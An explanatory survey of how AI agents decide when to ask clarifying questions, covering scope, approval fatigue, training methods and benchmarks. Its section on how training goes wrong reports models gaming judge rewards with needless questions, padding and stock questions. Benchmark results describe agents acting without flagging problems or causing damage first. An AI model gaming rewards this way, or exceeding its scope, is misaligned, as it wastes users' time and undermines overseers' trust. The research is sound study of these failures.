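The user can set the scope of a long task in detailed instructions, or the model can ask about it. The setting can also imply the scope, since anyone who opens a programming agent expects it to edit code. If an action might fall outside the scope, the model has to check with the user first. Every scope also has a stated or implied time limit, and the model must not continue past it unless the user confirms again.

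Within the scope of its task, the model should avoid irreversible side effects that the user hasn't authorised, choose reversible steps where it can, and tell the user what it has changed. If it is unsure whether a side effect is acceptable, it should normally pause, unless pausing would be worse than the risk.

Agreeing on the scope can prevent many later questions. If the user says "change anything in the test copy, spend nothing and don't email anyone", the agent can take hundreds of steps without asking because the limits are clear. Implied limits are harder to apply. The user may expect a job to take ten minutes while the agent plans for three hours, possibly without either noticing the mismatch.

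Anthropic's constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question without stopping work or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also says Claude should be especially careful just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

Claude should preferably raise doubts before it starts a task, because abandoning the work halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. For example, an agent moving customer records between systems may leave some customers in neither if it pauses midway. If it has doubts about a later step, it has to stop and raise them before the move begins.

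### How repeated approvals teach people to click yes

A simple way to prevent harmful actions is to have the user approve everything, as Claude Code does by default. A request for approval differs from a clarifying question because the agent already knows what it intends to do and only needs permission. Users soon find that approving is almost always the right choice.

Anthropic's classifier labeled 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's developer interface as irreversible. At that rate, someone asked to approve every action would see about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one. Reading each request carefully takes longer and hardly ever changes the answer, so they learn to click yes without reading. When a dangerous request comes, it looks like all the others. Security researchers call this habituation, and it also happens with web browser warnings.

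If a careful reading takes ten seconds, checking 125 requests takes almost 21 minutes. If the agent asked only about the one irreversible action, the user could spend a full minute on it and save almost 20 minutes. This works only if the agent recognises which actions are irreversible, so the designer should list the obvious ones, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people, instead of leaving them to the model's judgement.

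The growth of automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users fits this account but doesn't prove it. These users may have tired of clicking or learned that Claude was reliable, and Anthropic didn't measure whether people read the requests they approved. Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

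Cursor, which makes a programming agent, has a classifier review actions in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats that use the classifier interrupt the user, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the classifier let through. A classifier also can't supply a fact that only the user knows. For example, it may correctly judge that an email is harmless even though the agent is about to send it to the wrong customers.

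The request before an irreversible step should therefore look different from routine ones and include whatever the user needs to catch a mistake, such as the recipients, the amounts and any assumptions the agent has made. The user may not remember these from earlier and, judging by the smart-lock experiment, may not closely check points they have already answered a question about.

### A schedule for one task

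Suppose the owner of a small company with 2,140 customers tells an agent at nine o'clock, "Move our customers to the new price list and email them about it." The agent can use the billing system and the company's email. The owner has a meeting from half past nine until noon.

| Time | What the agent does | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads the price list and the billing records without changing anything | No |
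| 9:10 | Asks in one message whether customers pay the new price from 1 January or from their next renewal, and whether the 60 with negotiated prices keep them. Says that it will work on a copy and stop before it changes live prices or emails any customer | Yes |
| 9:15 | Adds the answers (next renewal, and yes) to a list of requirements and starts work on the copy | No |
| 9:40 | Rounds prices to the nearest 10p, as in the old list, and logs this as an assumption | No |
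| 10:20 | Finds that 12 customers pay in euros, which the new list doesn't cover. Posts a question, sets these customers aside and continues with the rest | No |
| 11:00 | Produces trial bills on the copy, checks them against the requirements and sends a sample email to the owner | No |
| 11:15 | Asks for approval to change the live prices and send the emails | Yes |

The agent has to ask about renewals first because nearly every bill and email depends on the answer. If it guessed wrong, the owner would come out of the meeting to find two hours of work to redo. The euro question affects only 12 customers and came up only when the agent worked out individual bills, so it can wait while the agent does the rest of the work. Rounding is easy to change on the copy, so the agent only needs to note its choice in the log.

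The final message could read:

> The new prices are ready to go live. 2,068 customers will get the email and pay the new price from their next renewal. The first renewals are on 3 January. The 60 customers with negotiated prices will keep them. I've rounded prices to the nearest 10p. I've left out 12 customers who pay in euros, because the list has no euro prices. I can't recall the emails once they're sent. Shall I go ahead?

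The owner reads this at noon, so the work is delayed by 45 minutes. The short delay is worth it for a chance to check an email to 2,068 people. If the owner hasn't replied by the evening, the agent should not change the prices or send the emails. The first renewal is not until January, so another day's delay does little harm.

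## Training a model to ask at the right rate

Telling a model to ask questions often has little effect, or makes it ask about clear and unclear requests alike, as the tests of coding agents showed. A developer who can retrain the model can instead reward it for asking when a question improves the result. But the benefit appears only after the user answers, and ordinary training usually judges the model's response before then.

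### Why preference training favours guessing

Developers commonly fine-tune assistants by having raters compare two replies to the same request, then training the model to be more likely to write replies like the ones they preferred. Suppose a user asks for "a football training plan for beginners" and is equally likely to mean soccer or American football. The scores below are invented and are out of ten.

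| Reply | Score for the reply alone | Average score at the end of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A full soccer plan | 7 | 5.5 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | 3 | 8 |

A rater who sees only the two replies prefers the plan, because the question contains no plan. But the soccer plan is worth 9 to half the users and 2 to the other half, an average of 5.5. Asking gets every user the right plan, worth 9, minus 1 for the trouble of answering, which leaves 8. The model therefore learns to guess if it is trained on the first column of scores and to ask if it is trained on the second.

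Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models so often assume one reading because raters dislike incomplete replies. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) offers some evidence from a comparison of when people and small open models used clarifying questions and other checks on understanding. Training the models to imitate good examples made no clear difference to how well they matched people. The match got worse as preference training went on, with an average correlation of −0.79. This fits the suspicion about training, but doesn't show that raters' dislike of incomplete replies is the cause.

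### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues moved the comparison one turn later. For each factual question in their training data, the method works like this:

1. One model writes six clarifying questions, and another gives a direct answer.
2. Simulated users, one for each answer that human annotators had accepted, reply to each clarifying question.
3. The model answers again after each reply.
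4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets a score from the same users.
5. Training favours the option with the higher score. In a tie, the direct answer wins.

If a direct answer would satisfy one of three users and asking a question first would satisfy two, asking is better. When all users want the same answer and the model already has it, asking can at best do as well as answering directly, so the model learns to answer.

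The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 1,960 test questions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the model's answers match the ones users wanted.

| Training | Share of questions on which it asked | Score, clear questions | Score, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0% | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Always asks, imitating examples | 100% | 37.6 | 26.5 |
| Always asks, rated on the question alone | 100% | 36.2 | 26.7 |
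| Always asks, rated on the later answer | 100% | 42.9 | 31.7 |
| Chooses, imitating examples | 40% | 35.3 | 23.5 |
| Chooses, rated on the later answer | 57% | 35.2 | 25.1 |

Rating only the clarifying question, with a reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary preferences, hardly helped, but rating the later answer led all three base models tested to ask better questions.

But the gain on clear questions is suspicious, because a question with one meaning shouldn't need clarifying. GPT-4 played the user in the test and knew the right answer, so its replies could have hinted at it, even though the researchers discarded any that contained it. The method was better at teaching the model what to ask than when to ask. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it chose which questions to clarify, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched the annotators' labels of ambiguity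 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% at random.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that also rewarded questions for what they led to. GPT-4 read descriptions of many invented people and wrote an ideal answer for each person to each of 550 everyday requests. A small model, Mistral 7B, then questioned a simulated version of each person without seeing the description. From every ten conversations, the researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of cases.

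Training on the questions alone made the answers worse, because the model kept asking questions instead of answering. Andukuri and colleagues fixed this by also training it on its own answers to the selected conversations. When it was trained on GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model made things up, because those answers contained personal details not mentioned in the conversation.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

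A question may also pay off several turns later, and an assistant can help in other ways, such as by suggesting an option. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score every kind of reply by simulating what comes next. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for up to two more turns, and the program repeats this three times. The reward is the average of

task success − a charge for length + a score for interactivity

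A model judge gives the interactivity score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model guesses that the user also wants to convert everything to lower case and remove common words, while CollabLLM first asks how the function should work. A judge that rates the helpfulness of each reply on its own scores the guess higher. A measure of immediate task success gives both replies zero, because the guess is wrong and the question contains no code. Only the score based on simulating the rest of the conversation is much higher for the question.

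The table compares the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and one of the trained versions.

| Model | Documents (similarity to the target) | Code that passed the tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM by asking 201 paid online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model. People using CollabLLM finished 10.4% sooner than those using the original model and 15.6% sooner than those using the model told to ask. One participant said the model told to ask "asked me the same questions over and over", and a CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information.

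The study required at least eight turns with the assistant, so it can't show whether people would welcome this behaviour when they want a quick answer. It also doesn't separate the effects of the questions and the suggestions. The reward favours asking. On the coding and maths tasks, a question and reply of 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process) lower the reward by 0.025. The judge can add up to 1 for interactivity, and its instructions describe a highly interactive assistant as one that asks all relevant questions.

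### Learning from a teacher that knows the preferences

A task such as making breakfast takes dozens of steps, and a score at the end doesn't show where the agent should have asked. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a teacher, a copy of the model that can see the user's preferences. Its method, Reflection-DPO, compares the agent's choice with the teacher's at every step.

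Suppose the student serves plain cereal and the teacher adds almonds. The student has no information about the almonds, so copying the teacher would only teach it to guess. Instead, the program has the student write a question that might have helped, such as one about toppings. If the question raises the student's probability for the teacher's action enough, the program trains the student to ask it. If not, the program trains the student on the teacher's action if that action was already plausible, and otherwise skips the step.

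When Patel and colleagues removed the questions and trained the student on the teacher's actions alone, it satisfied only 16.5% of the preferences of people outside its training data, which was worse than an untrained model that never asked. A student trained with the questions satisfied 42.9%, almost as many as for people in its training data (44.1%), presumably because it had learned how to find out preferences rather than what particular people liked.

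The student still asked too many questions, nine or ten for a typical task to which only five or six preferences applied. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a penalty for asking. Training on the most successful third of the student's own attempts, as in STaR-GATE, led to only two questions and no improvement over the untrained model. This method can't teach a model to ask questions it hardly ever tries, because it only selects from the model's own attempts.

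### How CIGAsk scores each question

The methods so far either reward whole conversations or need a teacher that knows the user's preferences. CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues describe in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, scores each question individually and adds a separate reward for deciding whether to ask.

The score is the counterfactual information gain. A fixed copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct final answer twice: once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with that reply removed. The gain is

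log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

using natural logarithms. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the copy gives the right figure a probability of 20%. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the user replies "as of December 31, 2019", the probability might rise to 60%. The gain is then log 3, or about 1.1. "Could you provide more context?" only gets the user to repeat the request, so the probability stays at 20% and the gain is zero. These probabilities are invented, but the paper's untrained model did ask the vague question and then gave a wrong figure.

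Unlike the information gain in the Battleship game, this measure requires the correct answer, so it can be used only in training. It rewards movement towards that answer, so a reply about something irrelevant earns little even if it removes a lot of uncertainty. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3 before adding it to the reward.

A question that the model never asks gets no such score, so the model also needs a reason to try asking. Li and colleagues use labels that mark each request as clear or ambiguous:

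| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking a question earns 0.6 more than not asking when a request is ambiguous, and 0.3 less when it is clear. If this bonus were the whole reward, a model should ask whenever it thinks the probability of ambiguity is above one-third. This threshold is approximate because training rescales the rewards by comparing five attempts at each request. The final part of the reward is the quality of the answer.

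The main test used 1,952 questions about financial documents, from a collection where about 16% of requests are ambiguous. The rows below are all for Qwen2.5-7B. Each trained version first learned to imitate about 1,300 example conversations.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose (ReAct) | 48.1 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
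| Reward for the answer only | 68.3 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and information gain | 73.6 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and bonus | 74.4 | 76% | 17% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus made the model ask much more often, mostly on ambiguous requests. Without the bonus, the few questions the model asked were about twice as likely to fail, for example because the model answered its own question before the user could. The information gain made the questions more useful but also led the model to ask about a larger share of clear requests, probably because a reply can help with those too.

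If 16% of requests are ambiguous, CIGAsk asks a question on about 36% of all requests, and about six in ten of those requests are clear, because clear requests are so common. It asks on about 32 more requests in every hundred than the version rewarded only for its answers, and it scores 11 points higher. If a point means one more right answer per hundred requests, the extra questions are worthwhile when a wrong answer is at least about three times as bad as a question. On another base model, Gemma 2 9B, CIGAsk asked on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so the share of its questions that go to clear requests depends heavily on the model.

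The copy of the model that scores the questions has to stay fixed during training. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, the answer score fell to 60.7 and the model asked questions on only 23% of ambiguous requests. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 also lowered the answer score, to about 70. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the differences.

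### What price to put on a question

CIGAsk penalises a needless question but treats every necessary one as free. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, charge for all of them. Their reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so α is how many points a question must add to accuracy to be worth asking. If a question would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75%, the model should ask when α is 2 and guess when α is 20.

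The model's instructions state both penalties, and the model learns to adapt to them. For each request and pair of penalties, the program simulates conversations in which the model answers, asks, or covers several readings. It finds the sequence of actions that does best on average over all the readings, so that a guess isn't favored just because it happened to be right in one conversation. It then trains the model on successful examples of that sequence.

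The table shows how often three models asked for clarification on factual questions at each penalty for asking. Berant and colleagues trained only the first model. The other two had the same goal in their instructions.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

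Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, but most of its answers still covered several interpretations, even when the penalty per word was high. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

Even with no penalty for asking, the trained model asked only about half the time, because a question doesn't always improve the answer. But it could ask only once per conversation. With neither a penalty nor that limit, a model can ask about everything that might matter, as the breakfast agent did. If the penalty is larger than the gain from any question, the model learns to guess every time, which is the fault the training was meant to correct.

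A designer can set the price from the minutes in the earlier calculation. If a question takes *q* minutes and a wrong guess wastes *L*, the price should be 100 × *q*/*L* points. The three cases in that section, each with a question of 1.5 minutes, need very different prices:

| Case | *L* in minutes | Price of a question |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong guess means redoing some work | 15 | 10 |
| The user can correct a wrong guess easily | 2 | 75 |
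| A wrong guess could destroy files | 600 | 0.25 |

A model trained with a fixed penalty of 10 for asking would ask too much in the second case and too little in the third, so it is better to make the penalty an input, as Berant and colleagues do. But their model is much better at adjusting how often it asks overall than at choosing which requests to ask about. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed the best response, the model made the right change for 45% of the factual questions and 62% of the financial ones.

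Other rewards discourage questions without setting an explicit penalty for each one. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes shrinking the reward with every step, so that a model can't gain by asking indefinitely. *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead favors asking. For a request with details removed, it subtracts 2 points for answering early and 0.8 for a question that covers none of the missing details. It adds 0.8 for a question that covers some of them and 1 for a question that covers them all. These values suit only requests that are known to be incomplete. Using them on ordinary requests would train the model to over-ask.

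### How the training can go wrong

A model may learn to ask questions that raise its reward without helping the user. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models in training learned to raise their scores from a small judge model with needless clarifying questions, long replies and repeated reassurance. Filters stopped some of these behaviors, and a reward based on length led to new ones. The behaviors were less effective at raising scores from a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

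A model could also exploit rewards for gaining information. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply changes what the agent does next. Asking "Could you tell me more?" could earn this reward because a long reply may change the next step without supplying the missing fact. To check for this, the paper compares such questions with targeted ones, such as a request for an order number, after adjusting for reply length.

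*Asking What Matters* describes another trick, in which the model learns a few stock questions that suit almost any bug report. Rewarding only questions that lead to a successful repair would discourage this, but scoring each set of questions would take a full run of the coding agent, of up to 30 steps. The paper instead combines four checks that need less computation, including whether the questions are varied and whether a typical user could answer them. One check favours questions about details that help with repairs. Without it, the model asked most about what the program should have done, simply because 65% of incomplete reports leave that out.

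Two other papers close these loopholes more directly. *IntentRL* (2026) subtracts points for questions that repeat an earlier one, stray from the topic or merely restate the request. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives credit for the conversation only if the final answer is correct, so a model can't get credit for questions alone.

The simulated user can also distort the reward. Suppose a question raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90% when the user knows what to reply, and each question carries a penalty of 20 points. A model trained with users who always know will learn to ask. If only half of real users know, the average gain is 15 points and the model should guess. The simulated user in CIGAsk always knows what it meant, although its instructions tell it to reply to vague questions by asking what the assistant needs. CollabLLM's simulator is less cooperative, since it is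 instructed to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes.

Unreliable replies from a simulated user can teach a model to ask too rarely. When Li and colleagues used a weaker model as the simulated user, it contradicted its own intended meaning in seven of the eight cases they checked. CIGAsk then learned to ask on 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. Developers should therefore have the simulator give wrong answers and say "not sure" as often as real users do. Using several simulators may also help, since STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to between 62% and 65% when other models played the user.

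A model trained to ask at the right rate on one kind of task may not do so on others. After training on code, CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions in a reading test, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. On a sample of people's Google searches, CIGAsk asked only 9.4% of the time, which Li and colleagues count as a success because it didn't over-ask. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators judged about 56% of the questions in that collection to be ambiguous, so the model may have gone back to guessing. Reflection-DPO worked for new people, but always on the same eight breakfast tasks.

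### Training or deciding at the time of use

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a program decide whether to ask on each request. On the breakfast tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR satisfied more preferences than Reflection-DPO with less than a quarter of the questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* found that prompts alone could also help, making models either quicker to finish or better at working out what the user meant.

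| | Training | Deciding at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer must be able to change the model | Prompting is enough |
| Data | Many requests with known good results, and a simulated user | Little or none, though examples help |
| Computing | Mostly in advance: 22 hours on eight H100 chips for CIGAsk | Extra work on every request |
| When costs change | Retrain, unless the price is an input | Change a number |
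| Main weakness | Habits may not suit new tasks | Errors in the model's probabilities lead to bad decisions |

Training makes the most sense for a product that handles many similar requests and has records of how they turned out. For example, a company that answers questions about invoices can remove the date or customer from old requests and check whether the model asks for the missing detail. It should leave many requests complete, in about the same proportion as in real use, or the model will learn that something is always missing.

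For a new product, or one with varied tasks, it is easier to start by deciding whether to ask at the time of use than by training the model. Users' replies can be recorded and later used as training data, including how often people don't know the answer. Both approaches still need a fixed confirmation step before payments and deletions.

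## Measuring whether an assistant asks too much or too little

An assistant that asks a clarifying question on 9% of requests may be asking too little, too much or both, because the rate doesn't show which requests it asked about. A useful test measures how often the assistant asks when a detail is missing, how often it asks when nothing is missing, and whether the user gets the right result.

### Two assistants compared

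In this invented example, two assistants receive the same 1,000 requests, and each would guess wrong on 200 of them if it didn't ask. Assistant A asks about 50 of those 200 and 40 others, while Assistant B asks about 180 of the 200 and 400 others. Each question takes 1.5 minutes. Precision is the share of an assistant's questions that were needed, and recall is the share of needed questions that it asked.

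| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests it asks about | 90 | 580 |
| Precision | 56% | 31% |
| Recall | 25% | 90% |
| Minutes lost if each missed question wastes 15 | 2,385 | 1,170 |
| Minutes lost if each missed question wastes 2 | 435 | 910 |

If each missed question wastes 15 minutes, A loses 135 minutes to the questions it asks and 2,250 to the 150 it should have asked but didn't. B loses 870 minutes to its questions and 300 to the 20 it missed, so B is better. If users can fix a wrong guess in 2 minutes, A is better, even though its behavior hasn't changed. If *L* is the number of minutes each missed question wastes, the ranking changes at about *L* = 5.7, where 135 + 150*L* equals 870 + 20*L*.

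A third assistant that asked on 90 requests chosen at random would have the same asking rate as A. On average, it would ask on only 18 of the 200 and lose 2,865 minutes at the higher figure.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 34% for A and 46% for B. B scores higher however much time a wrong guess wastes, so F1 can't be used to choose between them. Comparing each assistant with one that never asks and one that always asks is more informative. When a wrong guess wastes 2 minutes, never asking loses 400 minutes, which is less than either A or B loses. A does worse than never asking because its 50 useful questions save only half a minute each, a total of 25 minutes, while its 40 unnecessary ones waste 60 minutes. When a wrong guess wastes 15 minutes, always asking loses 1,500 minutes, which is less than A loses.

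### How to build a paired test

To measure both kinds of error, a tester needs pairs of requests that differ in one detail:

1. Take a complete request with a known good result, such as a dinner booking for four.
2. Remove one detail, such as the number of guests. Check that different values would lead to different results and that the user's files and messages don't contain the answer.
3. Give the assistant both versions, with the same tools and memory.
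4. If it asks, have the user reply, and let the assistant finish the job.
5. Pass the pair only if the assistant asked for the missing detail in one version, didn't ask in the other, and got both results right.

If the policy allows a stated assumption for that detail, the tester should accept one in step 5.

Half the requests in such a test are incomplete, compared with a fifth in the example above. B asks on 90% of incomplete requests and 50% of complete ones, so its precision would be 64% in the test and 31% in use. Testers should therefore report the two asking rates separately and weight them by how common incomplete requests are in the product.

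The final result should be scored separately, because an assistant can ask good questions and still do the task badly. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gives models 333 clinical tasks and checks, among other things, whether they ask the questions each case requires. Claude Opus 5 asked 89.9% of those questions and reached the right diagnosis 90.7% of the time, but it completed the required steps with its tools in only 44.1% of tasks and passed only 29.4% under the strict standard. An assistant can also get the right result from a lucky guess, as with the San Francisco roster.

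An average score can also hide a serious mistake. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) flags safety-critical errors separately, so high marks elsewhere can't cancel them. A test of restaurant bookings could flag guesses about allergies in the same way, so that fifty good guesses about seating don't make up for guessing about a shellfish allergy.

Scoring also has to account for cases where asking a question would be wrong. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, instructs graders not to penalise an assistant for sending someone with chest pain to emergency care without asking questions. It also allows an assistant to renew a prescription with few questions, unless the patient has a high-risk condition or takes several medicines.

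Small differences in scoring rules can change whether a reply passes. When the need for emergency care depends on facts the user hasn't given, the health test HealthBench accepts either a question or an answer that covers the possible situations. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) originally used a narrower rule that required the model to seek the missing facts. A reply that covered every situation without asking for those facts could pass under HealthBench's rule and fail under the narrower one.

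### Agents that should act and agents that should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent paired test. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated settings, such as travel booking and file management. Each pair has one version in which the agent has everything it needs and another with a single change that makes it wrong to act, so the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification. The reasons for stopping fall into eight groups, including a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, contradictory demands and a broken tool.

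The agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random averages at most 25%. The program checks the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message, so an agent fails if it sends the payment and then says it won't.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models correctly handled the version where they should act 80.6% of the time, and the version where they should stop 59.1% of the time. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and 65.4% of those it should have stopped. Claude was right on 76.5% of the tasks it should have done and 79.0% of those it should have stopped, making it the only model that was better at stopping than at acting.

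Only two of the eight groups are closely related to clarifying questions. The models passed between 34% and 69% of pairs when a detail was missing, and between 19% and 53% when the instruction was ambiguous. Even in these groups, the test doesn't distinguish a good question from a flat refusal, although the user would much prefer the question.

The failures differed in how much harm they would do. In 19.7% of the tasks where agents should have stopped, they went ahead without raising any problem. In 17.8%, they held back but never told the user why. In 2.6%, they did damage before noticing the problem, for example by cancelling a flight when the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The agents were no more likely to stop when a task would change something than when it only required a report. A good policy would make them more careful with changes, since a user can discard a report.

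When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Su and Cardie found a similar weakness with ambiguous questions.

A language model wrote the tasks and the simulated settings. Three people each checked 100 of the pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. Each model did each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

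### Under-asking in longer conversations

An assistant may ask a good first question and then get a vague answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations, which pair each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of simulated user. The assistant should answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to clarify. It should ask again if the user is vague, off the subject, self-contradictory or factually wrong.

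The drop in accuracy that Luo and colleagues report between turns seems to come mostly from how they count correct decisions. They conclude that models increasingly answer too early as a conversation gets longer. GPT-4.1 falls from 77.7% correct decisions on the first turn to 56.9% on the second, and all ten models show a similar drop. But for every model, the second-turn figure is within a point of its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average across the six kinds of user, so the table appears to count a second turn as correct only if the first was correct too. A figure counted this way falls with every turn, even if the model decides equally well each time.

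The results are clearer when separated by kind of user. The third column below averages the results for the four kinds whose replies didn't resolve the ambiguity.

| Model | Asked on the first turn | Asked again after an unhelpful reply | Answered after a precise reply | Answered after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 94% | 37% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 49% | 15% |
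| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 81% | 69% | 41% |
| o3 | 72% | 68% | 56% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 45% | 97% | 73% |

Six of the ten models, including the first two in the table, asked more readily on the second turn than on the first when another question was needed. Their main fault was asking again after the user had already answered or had told them to proceed. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, usually answered after one question, whatever the reply. These results therefore show that some models ask too little in longer conversations, but not that models generally do.

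The test also has no complete requests, so it can't measure whether a model asks unnecessary questions at the start. Some of its ambiguous requests hardly need a question. For example, it includes "Recommend a good movie", which a model can answer well with a short list of different films.

AskBench, the test in *When and What to Ask*, follows each conversation through to the final answer. It has two sets of 400 questions, adapted from existing tests of maths, medicine, science and reasoning. One set leaves out details, and the other adds confident false claims that the assistant has to correct. A second model plays the user, reveals only what the assistant asks for, and marks the final answer. The assistant has three turns.

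| Model, on questions with missing details | Right answers | Got every missing detail before answering | Asked after it had them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ask | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |

Gemini answered correctly more than half the time but seldom collected all the missing details. Some of those details may not have affected the answer, or Gemini may have recognised questions from well-known public tests. Either way, the share of correct answers alone would have overstated how well it asked questions. The trained model's lead is also less certain than it looks, because the same judge model scored it in training and in the test.

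*When and What to Ask* also tested the trained model on another collection that includes clear tasks. After training, the model asked on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%, but it did only 62.5% of the clear ones without asking, down from 100%. Every figure for clear tasks is a multiple of one-eighth, so there were probably only eight of them. That is too few to estimate how much the model over-asks, which is why a paired test needs as many complete requests as incomplete ones.

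### Health questions and the newest models

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which tests whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) described this behaviour as still unreliable in that year's models.

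The most recent scores on the context-seeking theme come from the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which uses the 1,000 hardest conversations. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 22.9 out of 100, and a version trained for medical conversations scored 47.3. The training examples included conversations in which the user held back some facts and the reply asked about them.

Part of such a gain can come from longer replies, which tend to meet more of the criteria. The same report compares two ways of rewarding a model during training. The model trained the first way scored higher on the hard conversations, 56.2 against 50.5, but its answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, it scored 3.8 and the other model scored 31.9. The context-seeking scores aren't adjusted for length, so it's unclear from them how much of the improvement came from better questions.

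*InclusionMed* (2026) dropped the original HealthBench because the scores of eight very different models were too close together to tell them apart. It used HealthBench Professional instead, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians, and sorted the marking criteria by what they assess. For gathering information and clarifying, the best ten models overall met these shares of the criteria, weighted by importance:

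| Model | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2% |

This was the weakest of eight categories for seven of the ten models. The median score for medical accuracy, for example, was 72.4%, compared with 66.1% here. These scores aren't comparable with those for the context-seeking theme, because the conversations, users and graders all differ.

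Newer models seem to ask better questions about health, at least in OpenAI's own comparison. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians reviewed 3,500 replies, some written by models and some by other physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek necessary context than older models or the physicians who wrote replies. OpenAI gives no figure for this failure. Those physicians were also writing replies to a conversation rather than questioning a patient in person.

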